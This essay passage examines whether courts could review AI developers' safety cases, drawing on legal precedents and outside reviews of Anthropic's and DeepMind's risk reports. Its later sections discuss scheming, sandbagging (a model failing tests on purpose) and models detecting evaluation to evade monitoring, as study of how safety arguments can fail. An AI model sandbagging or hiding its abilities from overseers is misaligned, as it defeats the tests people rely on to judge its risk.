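Horizons' *Scientists must get used to it* raises the obvious objection to the collider cases, that judges don't know enough science. Johnson replies that judges can examine conflicts of interest and untested assumptions without mastering the physics, and that a court shouldn't refuse a case because it is hard. This reply is convincing about who wrote the safety paper and who paid them. It is less convincing about whether an assumption is reasonable, because the judge will need another expert to point out that a paper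 makes an unusual number of assumptions.

Scientists may find the approach unfair. Johnson imagines one saying, "If I've made a mistake, then point it out to me." Johnson agrees that vague suspicion has no place in a debate between physicists, but thinks a court has to weigh the chance of an undiscovered error when other people's lives depend on the result. Johnson also accepts that a general distrust of science "proves too much." Astronomers once thought the Sun went around the Earth, but nobody would ban telescopes because of it. The factors are meant to separate reasonable doubts from doubts that apply to everything.

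A test for independence may not separate safe projects from unsafe ones well in a small field. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and many of the others know them. If nearly every qualified expert has a stake in the project, the test will count against every large collider, safe or not. It would have counted heavily against the LHC, which has so far done no harm. Frontier AI has a similar problem, since many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that sell them.

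A more serious difficulty comes from the formula itself. Johnson's factors help a judge estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, but the total risk also depends on how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. Suppose Norwell writes two careless safety cases, one for Tern and one for a chess program, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the argument for Tern is flawed, the yearly risk of an attack that kills a thousand people might be one in 100,000. For the chess program, it might be one in ten billion. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the yearly risk from Tern and one in 100 billion to that from the chess program. A judge who considered only who wrote the two safety cases and how they were written would still rate them equally bad.

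So a judge can't ignore the science entirely. With the LHC, even someone who distrusted CERN's assessors would have needed some idea of how likely a dangerous black hole was, apart from their assurances. Johnson acknowledges that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous, and treats the chance of a flaw as a rough upper limit on the risk, though the actual risk could be far lower.

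*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, that if tiny probabilities count, a critic could block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. It argues that this hardly matters for AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That may be a fair answer about advanced AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle the case of a single product such as Tern, for which the company claims a risk of one in five million and its critics may have no number.

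These difficulties could matter less if the judge sent the assessment back instead of stopping the experiment. Johnson has in mind an injunction, and a judge would need strong grounds to order one on the basis of conflicts of interest alone. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested that one team should assess a risky experiment as objectively as possible while a second team tries to prove that it is dangerous. A judge who found that only Norwell's own staff had assessed Tern could require a second team with no stake in the release, without deciding who was right about the biology. The judge would still need to know enough to order this for Tern and not for the chess program.

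## Court review when the applicant writes the assessment

Most NEPA cases concern a public agency's report, whereas Norwell would write its own safety case. Australia's offshore gas industry is a closer comparison because the company writes the assessment and a regulator decides whether to accept it. British police forces are public bodies, but they assess facial recognition technology that they already want to use and that they buy from companies that keep parts of it secret.

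### Gas wells in the Timor Sea

An Australian company that wants to drill offshore must submit an environment plan to NOPSEMA, the offshore petroleum regulator. In the plan, the company must demonstrate that it will reduce environmental risks to an acceptable level and to "as low as reasonably practicable." An environment plan is therefore much closer to a safety case than an environmental impact statement is, because a company that reports an unacceptable risk won't get its plan accepted. The company must also show that it consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the work may affect, and that it responded appropriately. If the regulator is "reasonably satisfied" on every point, it must accept the plan.

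In October 2021, the energy company Santos submitted a plan to drill up to eight wells in the Barossa gas field, 138 kilometers north of the Tiwi Islands. The regulator twice asked for more information, including about consultation, and accepted the third version in March 2022. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the clan whose land is closest to the site, went to court because Santos had not consulted his people. A judge set the acceptance aside that September, and Santos appealed.

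The Federal Court of Australia's appeal ruling, *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022), quotes at length from what Santos itself had written about the islanders. The company had described the sea around the islands as significant to the islanders, and listed sacred sites and places where they collected food along coasts the project might affect. But it had contacted only their land council, apparently by emailing an information package.

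Santos argued that "interests" meant legal interests, which would exclude a cultural or spiritual connection to the sea. The regulator supported Santos in court, and both warned that nobody could consult every person with such a connection. The three appeal judges disagreed and upheld the decision to cancel the acceptance. They said that well-run meetings could be enough but "superficial or token" efforts would not be. They also said that consultation gives a company information it might not otherwise receive.

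So the judges caught an omission that an expert regulator had missed in three versions of the plan. They didn't need to know about drilling, because they could compare what Santos had written about the islanders with its list of people consulted. Norwell would make a similar mistake if it named vaccine laboratories as the most likely source of a stolen pathogen but didn't consult any.

The judges did not consider whether the wells were safe enough, because Tipakalippa's complaint was about consultation. The regulator's formal conclusion, as quoted in the judgment, listed seven of the eight criteria for accepting a plan and left out the one requiring an acceptable level of risk. This may be only a slip. The outcome did not depend on that criterion, even though it is the closest of the eight to the purpose of a safety case.

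### The pipeline case

Santos also had a separate plan, which the regulator had accepted in 2020, to lay a 262-kilometer pipeline. On October 30, 2023, three Tiwi Islanders sued the company itself. They argued that Santos had to revise the plan because a significant new risk to their cultural heritage had emerged. The court halted the work three days later, then allowed it only at the northern end of the route.

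According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Munkara v Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2024), Justice Charlesworth heard 23 Indigenous witnesses and ten experts and received 25 expert reports. The ruling came on January 15, 2024, 11 weeks after the suit began, which is about half the time between Norwell's models. A court that treats a dispute as urgent can therefore work much faster than in the typical NEPA case.

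The islanders lost. They said the pipeline would disturb two ancestral beings, a rainbow serpent and the Crocodile Man, but the islanders who testified disagreed about whether the stories about these beings extended to the pipeline's route. The judge also found that parts of a "cultural mapping" exercise by one of the islanders' experts lacked integrity, and that there was only a negligible chance the pipeline would damage archaeological objects.

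The judge also ruled that a risk is "new" only if it arises from facts that came into existence after the regulator approved the plan. Other provisions are supposed to deal with risks that existed all along. If AI law copied this rule without those provisions, it would leave a large gap. Suppose a customer discovers three months after release that Tern can design toxins. The model had that ability at release, so Norwell could argue that the risk was not new. To close the gap, a legislature would have to require a revision whenever the company learns something important about a model, even if it was always true.

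The two cases also suggest that the choice of defendant matters. Tipakalippa challenged the regulator's decision, so the judges worked from the documents the regulator had seen and mostly had to interpret one phrase. The islanders in the pipeline case sued the company, and the court held a full trial about whether the risk existed. The islanders had to prove the risk, whereas whoever writes a safety case is supposed to prove that the system is safe.

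### More consultation, or better plans?

*Federal Court ruling on Barossa pipeline gets Santos out of hot water*, by the Australian corporate responsibility campaign group ACCR, estimates that the project lost 16 months and that regulatory delays could have cost it $800 million. Critics can also lose money. Santos reports that the court ordered the Environmental Defenders Office, which represented the islanders in the pipeline case, to pay all of Santos's legal costs, about A$9 million, after the office had volunteered to do so. Such an order may discourage weak claims, but it could also deter groups with good ones.

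Companies had strong reasons to consult more people after 2022. Johnson Winter Slattery (2022), a law firm, advised them to take particular care to show how and why they chose whom to consult. A company could follow this advice by listening to more people or by explaining its choices at greater length. Delic and Blight, in *Santos' Pipe(line) Dream*, note that many people see consultation with First Nations groups as "a mere procedural speed bump," and argue that the ruling proved them wrong.

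The government replaced the regulations in January 2024, but both sides in the pipeline case agreed that the meaning of the critical provisions had not changed.

The rulings don't show whether later plans were better, and the pipeline plan can't be used to test this because the regulator accepted it two years before Tipakalippa won. But a researcher could run a reasonable test using public documents. Companies have to justify in the plan any measures they adopt because of consultation, so the researcher could count those measures before and after 2022 and ask engineers which ones reduced a real risk. If companies held many more meetings but adopted few useful measures, that would support the skeptics.

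### Facial recognition in Cardiff

In 2017, South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition. Cameras compared the faces of passersby with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to stop anyone the software matched. The system scanned Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest, and he sued. He lost at first, but in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the police's use of the system unlawful.

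One problem was the police's data protection impact assessment, a legally required document on the risks to people whose data an organization processes. The judges thought some of the criticisms of it were unfair, since the police had discussed privacy and had made clear that the cameras would scan large numbers of people. The assessment failed because the police had assumed that their policy was lawful, when it left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. In its order, the Court of Appeal declared the assessment inadequate "as a consequence" of that legal error.

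The part about bias is more useful for safety cases. British public bodies must pay "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the judges called this a duty "of process and not outcome," like NEPA. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, and the lower court had counted this in the police's favor. The appeal judges said this had the order backwards, because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority find out whether there is bias.

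The police offered several reasons why they hadn't needed to test the software. Officers checked every match before stopping anyone, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too, and that the police learned nothing about the software from the checks. An officer had also reviewed 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false ones involved white people. The judges rejected this evidence because nobody knew the racial makeup of the crowd that had walked past the cameras. If the crowd was 99.5% white, everyone else would make up 0.5% of the crowd but 1.5% of the false alerts, three times their share. If it was 95% white, their share of the false alerts would be less than a third of their share of the crowd.

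The manufacturer, NEC, said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges found the secrecy understandable, but held that a public authority could not rely on it to fulfill its own duty. They declined to decide whether NEC's witness or Bridges's expert was right about the software.

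*Bridges* goes further than most of the NEPA rulings since *Seven County*. The judges refused to accept explanations in place of a test, and they didn't have to predict what the test would find. In the earlier calculation, a written explanation was Norwell's cheapest choice as long as judges were likely to accept it.

### What the tests found

South Wales Police stopped using the cameras after the ruling. In March 2022 it announced new trials, which it described as part of its response to the judgment (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). That summer, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, sent actors, extras and police cadets through the crowds at five police deployments in Cardiff and London. It later compared the video with photographs of the participants and 178,000 other face images, with equal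 numbers from each demographic group.

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) reports that the system, at its default setting, recognized 89% of the participants on a watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passerby in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Earlier versions had recognized 72% and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000.

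Whether the system treated ethnic groups equally depended on how similar two faces had to be before it reported a match. The table shows false matches against the 178,000 other images, a much longer list than the police would normally use.

| Match threshold | Participants wrongly matched | Difference between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | 0 | None |
| 0.62 | 1 | Not statistically significant |
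| 0.60 (default) | 7 | Not statistically significant |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More | Significantly more Black participants |

Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher. ITV News's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the force's chief constable said the study confirmed that the way it used the system did not discriminate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the study confirmed that the technology was biased and that the police could reduce the bias only by choosing the right settings. The police's conclusion is a little too strong, because with only seven people wrongly matched at 0.6, the test would probably have missed all but a very large difference.

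The ruling was probably a major reason for the tests, at least in Wales, but perhaps not the only one. London's Metropolitan Police, which Bridges had not sued, obtained the funding in August 2021, and Mansfield does not mention the ruling in his list of the study's objectives. Fear of further lawsuits also motivated the Welsh force, whose assistant chief constable said the work since 2020 would help its policies "withstand the most robust legal challenge."

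The laboratory later reused the experiment's method and images to test a rival live system, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

False alerts have since become rare. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that only ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, compared with 208 of the 290 in the Welsh officer's review. Better software probably explains much of the drop, but the figures also come from different forces.

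### Known bias in the national database

The appeal judges hoped that every force planning to use facial recognition would check it for bias. British police also use a different program to compare photographs of suspects with about 19 million custody images in a national database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the government commissioned independent tests of this program in the winter of 2023, more than three years after the ruling.

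The results, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), were much worse than those for the live cameras. The laboratory searched for people who were not in its test database. At a threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, and the program still found 92% of the people who were in the database.

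Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Their national council raised the threshold, which reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The public found out in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the government and police.

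The government replied that trained staff check every match and that it had bought a new program without significant bias. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This finding supports the appeal judges' doubts about relying on human checks.

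The police chiefs had the information that a process duty is meant to produce, and they went back to the biased setting anyway. A judge might have ruled against them, but nobody could sue over test results they had never seen. If Norwell's safety team found in a private test that Tern was dangerous, the company could also ignore the result, unless the law required it to publish the result or send it to a regulator.

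The ruling had a clearer effect on the police's written rules. The Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy limits live facial recognition to three kinds of deployment, specifies who can be on a watchlist and requires a written assessment each time. The High Court upheld the policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) because it had fixed the faults found in *Bridges*. The claimants didn't raise the equality duty, and the court refused to consider expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because these had no bearing on whether the policy was lawful. The government has since promised an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

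### From public bodies to a private developer

No judge in these cases directly reviewed whether a private company had properly assessed its own product. In Tipakalippa's case, the judges reviewed the regulator's decision to accept the plan, and Johnson Winter Slattery points out that the first judge made no finding on whether Santos had failed to consult anyone it should have. In *Bridges*, the police, not NEC, had the duty to investigate bias.

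A legislature could copy the Australian arrangement if it wanted judges to check Norwell's safety case without holding a trial about biological weapons. A regulator would have to be satisfied with the safety case, and critics could challenge the regulator's decision in court. Critics would still need the right to sue, which nobody disputed in Tipakalippa's case but which would be harder to establish in a case about an AI model.

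*Bridges* suggests that governments could also put pressure on Norwell as its customers. If a public hospital had a legal duty to investigate Tern before using it, Norwell's trade secrets would not excuse the hospital from doing so. Norwell might have to allow an independent test or lose the sale. This would work only for public customers and for harms they have a duty to investigate. A hospital might ask whether Tern gives worse advice to women, but would have little reason to ask whether it helps terrorists.

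Bias in facial recognition is also unusually easy to test. The laboratory could count the cameras' mistakes by sending about 400 people past them, but it couldn't measure the risk of a biological attack that way. A judge who told Norwell to run a test would therefore have to accept a substitute, such as the trial with novices. Unless a regulator designed the test, Norwell would choose the substitute itself, and that kind of discretion worries Selbst.

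## Which faults in AI safety cases a procedural test would catch

Norwell's freedom to choose its own test is an invented example, but outside reviewers have found similar weaknesses in documents from real AI companies. The reviewers weren't writing for judges, so some of their best criticisms might fail in court.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The risk reports are much like safety cases, because Anthropic uses them to argue that particular dangers from its models are low.

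In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

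Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept the main criticism.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals that its developers did not intend. Some are about the models, such as that they probably can't do much in secret and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring the models that staff use inside the company. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

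In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

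METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it found. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it would have been more informative to tell readers the figure was about two.

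So the public report had understated the acceleration, or at least the chance that it was large. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team roughly the same access as an employee.

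### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, in which a misaligned model hides what it is doing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

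The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers looked for reasons to doubt the premises, using Assurance 2.0, a method for finding any credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, because people who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Each reviewer first listed concerns alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three arguments against the safety case.

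DeepMind supports the first premise partly by comparing the model with human employees. It says that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labeled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples," but the reviewers found neither a formal threat model nor worked examples.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm. DeepMind could also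 reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument is about sabotage.

DeepMind cited two papers as evidence of expert consensus that a harmful model would need situational awareness. The reviewers thought the papers showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The second premise depends on tests. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities needed to cause harm in real use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test).

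The reviewers weighed each test by asking how much more likely its result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers because these would have been too subjective, but an invented example shows why sandbagging (failing a test on purpose) matters. Suppose Norwell thinks Tern is as likely as not to be able to deceive its overseers, and then Tern fails a test of deception. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, Norwell can be about 90% sure that Tern lacks it (0.95 ÷ 1.05). But if a capable model would fail on purpose 80% of the time, Norwell can be only 54% sure (0.95 ÷ 1.75), even though the safety case would report the same failed test.

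DeepMind listed some doubts about its argument, but it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers still praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

Much of the reviewers' advice concerns what a developer should write down. A safety case should specify which decision it supports, what counts as harm, which tools and safeguards belong to the system, and what would show that the argument no longer holds. If evidence must stay confidential, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The reviewers also advise developers to provide evidence about how the company works, because industries such as aviation never rely on product tests alone.

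A judge could check for most of these without understanding how Gemini works, so the list could be a good starting point for a legal standard. The reviewers also say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before doing anything else. A court does much the same when it remands a decision.

### Company frameworks and older safety practice

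In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions about them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

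All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The companies often used words such as "severe" without a measurable test and phrases such as "may consider" that left them free to do nothing. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not whether they keep their promises or whether the promises would work. They are also from 2025, and Anthropic has since changed some of its thresholds. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, where the scorers worked, also helped plan the DeepMind review, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

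In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued more broadly that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. In other industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system's retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence. AI researchers have mostly proposed testing a finished model and arguing that it is safe because nobody found a serious problem. One published argument about cyberattacks presented evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence was enough. The criticism is mainly about research proposals, so it is weaker evidence about what AI companies do.

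### How the faults would fare in court

We would expect judges to catch omissions, unexplained reversals and ignored evidence, but to miss weak inferences, poor tests and facts the company never disclosed. This assumes a law that required all these documents, made companies give judges the files behind them, and told judges to defer as much as they now do under NEPA. The table compares each fault with the nearest defect that courts recognize in environmental reviews. The verdicts are predictions, and a different judge could decide several of them differently.

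| Fault | Nearest defect in court | Would a deferential court send the document back? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: overlooks acceleration before full automation | Leaves out an important aspect | Yes |
| Anthropic, February: counts a missing answer as a "no" | Contradicts the evidence | Probably not for this alone |
| Anthropic, February: small, badly designed survey | Unsupported assumption | No |
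| Anthropic, August: leaves a doubt about acceleration out of the public version | Contradicts the evidence | Could go either way |
| Anthropic, August: withholds examples of weak monitoring | Ignores contrary evidence | Only if the company's files contain no reasonable answer to them |
| Anthropic, August: methods can't confidently rule out misalignment | Too little study | No |
| DeepMind: gives no real evidence that human oversight prevents severe harm | Unsupported assumption | Yes |
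| DeepMind: cites papers that support only a weaker claim | Unsupported assumption | Probably not |
| DeepMind: overlooks cases such as CrowdStrike | Ignores contrary evidence | Only if someone raised them in time |
| DeepMind: does not rule out sandbagging | Unsupported assumption | No |
| DeepMind: doesn't explain why its own doubts are acceptable | Missing explanation | Yes |
| DeepMind: does not define "severe harm" | Too vague for useful comment | Probably |
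| Frameworks: weaken commitments without justification | Missing explanation | Yes |
| Frameworks: set no measurable limit on risk | Too vague for useful comment | Only if the law requires such a limit |
| Research proposals: say little about design and training | Leaves out an important aspect | Probably not |

Anthropic's February report is the simplest case. A judge would not need to estimate how fast AI research was moving to see that the report considered full automation but not the partial acceleration that might come first. Anthropic could call this omission a choice about scope, but METR argued that partial acceleration could contribute to the same danger.

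DeepMind's claim about human oversight would probably fail too. We expect a deferential judge to accept a weak inference, but DeepMind claimed to have examples and gave none, so the judge could reject the claim without deciding whether Google's employees could cause a disaster. The Forest Service lost *Oregon Wild* over a similarly unsupported claim. If DeepMind had cited one mediocre study, it might have won. Its use of the two papers on situational awareness would probably survive review, because a judge would have to interpret the papers to see the problem.

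Missing explanations are easy to spot and fix. If a company weakens a commitment without giving a reason, the judge has no reasoning to defer to. But one paragraph about new research might satisfy the judge, even if the real reason was competition. DeepMind could similarly add a page explaining why it accepts each doubt.

The judge would probably send back DeepMind's safety case for not defining "severe harm," because nobody can tell exactly what it claims without a definition. But a judge who reviews only procedure couldn't demand a measurable limit on risk unless the law required one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outsiders should focus on producing and publishing more evidence instead of checking the claims companies make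 now. A court could make Norwell state its claim more precisely, but it would have trouble ordering research that nobody yet knows how to do.

Judicial review would probably not catch the weak survey, the possible sandbagging or the failure to rule out misalignment. These may be the most serious faults in the table, but each concerns method. A deferential judge would see that the companies had gathered evidence and would leave them to interpret it. Anthropic's list of limitations would also help the company, because judges look for doubts that a company ignored.

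METR's own estimate of the acceleration shows why a judge might not want to choose between methods. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on an index of AI benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A judge would probably have accepted almost any figure in that range if Anthropic had defended it.

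Judges can catch mistakes like the missing survey answer, where Anthropic's summary didn't match its data. But judges tend to forgive mistakes that don't affect the result. Anthropic could argue that one answer made no difference, although this argument is weaker if the survey is small.

A procedural test could catch undisclosed facts if judges could see the company's files. The internal version of Anthropic's August report contained the monitoring examples that worried METR, so a judge could ask how the company had dealt with them. If the files contained a reasonable answer, Anthropic would win. If the law let judges see only the public version, they would not know that the examples existed.

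The doubt about acceleration is a harder case. A judge who read both versions would see that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. But its private estimate was also below two, so the public statement was not exactly false, and anyone who made a decision from the private version had seen the doubt. Anthropic would probably win if the law protected only the quality of its decisions, and might lose if the law also protected the public's understanding of the risk. But if opponents might read the private version, Anthropic's lawyers could remove the doubt from it too.

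As with late objections under NEPA, a judge could ignore the CrowdStrike example unless someone had raised it before DeepMind made its decision. The external review came out in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public summary of the model's tests. If the law gave experts a chance to comment before a model's release, a company would have to answer counterexamples like this one, and a judge could easily check whether it had.

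A procedural test would probably not catch the largest omission in the table, the failure to cover design and training. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system's whole life, but since *Seven County*, judges have mostly let agencies decide how far an analysis should reach. A company could reasonably say that its safety case was only about releasing a finished model. A legislature could remove this defense by requiring every safety case to cover design and training.

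Even if a judge found a serious fault, the model might stay on the market. In all three of its 2026 reviews described here, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, including where it found Anthropic's arguments weak. Under *Seven County*, Anthropic could cite that agreement as evidence that a better analysis would not have changed its decision. For Opus 4.6, though, METR agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

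## Who could sue over an AI safety case under present law

Even a very weak safety case stays in force unless somebody can bring it before a judge. A procedural suit like those under NEPA needs four things:

1. a legal duty to assess the risk
2. a decision that a court can review
3. a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone with an injury that the court can remedy
4. a record of what the decision-maker knew.

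The Utah railway case had all four. The Surface Transportation Board had to write an impact statement, it approved the line, most of the oil trains would have crossed Eagle County, and the Board had thousands of pages on file. As of December 2026, an outsider who distrusts Norwell's safety case would have trouble with all four.

Standing would be hard to establish even under a much better law. Suppose Tern adds one in five million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand Americans. In a population of 330 million, each person's yearly chance of dying rises by about one in 1.65 trillion. If the true risk were 100 times higher, the increase would still be only about one in 16.5 billion. Judges usually want an injury that sets the plaintiff apart from everyone else, which is why the American government argued that Luis Sancho could not sue over a risk to the whole world. Someone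 whose computers an AI agent had already attacked would have an easier time.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that reaches the frontier with less computing power falls outside it, though a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must:

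- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than a model's release, and say how far outside evaluators were involved
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

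A catastrophic risk here is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Norwell's threshold covers only attacks that kill at least a thousand people, so its framework would have to cover smaller attacks too.

The law doesn't require a safety case. Norwell could publish a summary saying that novices did equally badly with Tern and with a search engine, without arguing that this makes Tern safe enough. The law also doesn't specify how good an assessment has to be, and mostly holds a company to its own promises. If Norwell promises in its framework to test the final version of each model, its trial on an older version of Tern breaks the law. If the framework says that Norwell "may consider" retesting after further training, the same trial is probably legal. Stelling and colleagues found similar phrases in many company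 frameworks, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep them.

The duty to justify changes is more useful, because some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. But the law requires only a justification, and a vague one might be enough.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits that was in an earlier version of the bill but is not in the final law.

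The lower maximum weakens Norwell's financial incentive to rerun its trial, which would cost $500,000. If the company faces a $1 million penalty for a single violation, the rerun saves money on average only when the chance of a penalty is above 50%, whereas the threshold would have been 5% with a $10 million penalty.

Private individuals can sue in one situation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the law lets whistleblowers go to court over retaliation. Suppose Norwell's biologist reasonably believes that Tern poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, sends her memo to the attorney general and loses her job. If she shows that the memo contributed to her dismissal, Norwell has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The judge might well read the memo, but would be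 deciding why she was fired, not whether one day was long enough for the trial. An outside consultant who ran the trial would not be protected, because the late changes to the bill removed contractors.

The public will learn fairly little about how the law is working. The first yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information.

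### New York, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar design. The version that the New York State Senate published in March 2025 required large developers to adopt a written safety protocol before releasing a model, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and keep the complete text for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. New York has since amended the act, so the 2025 text does not establish what developers must do today.

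The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model by a formal decision.

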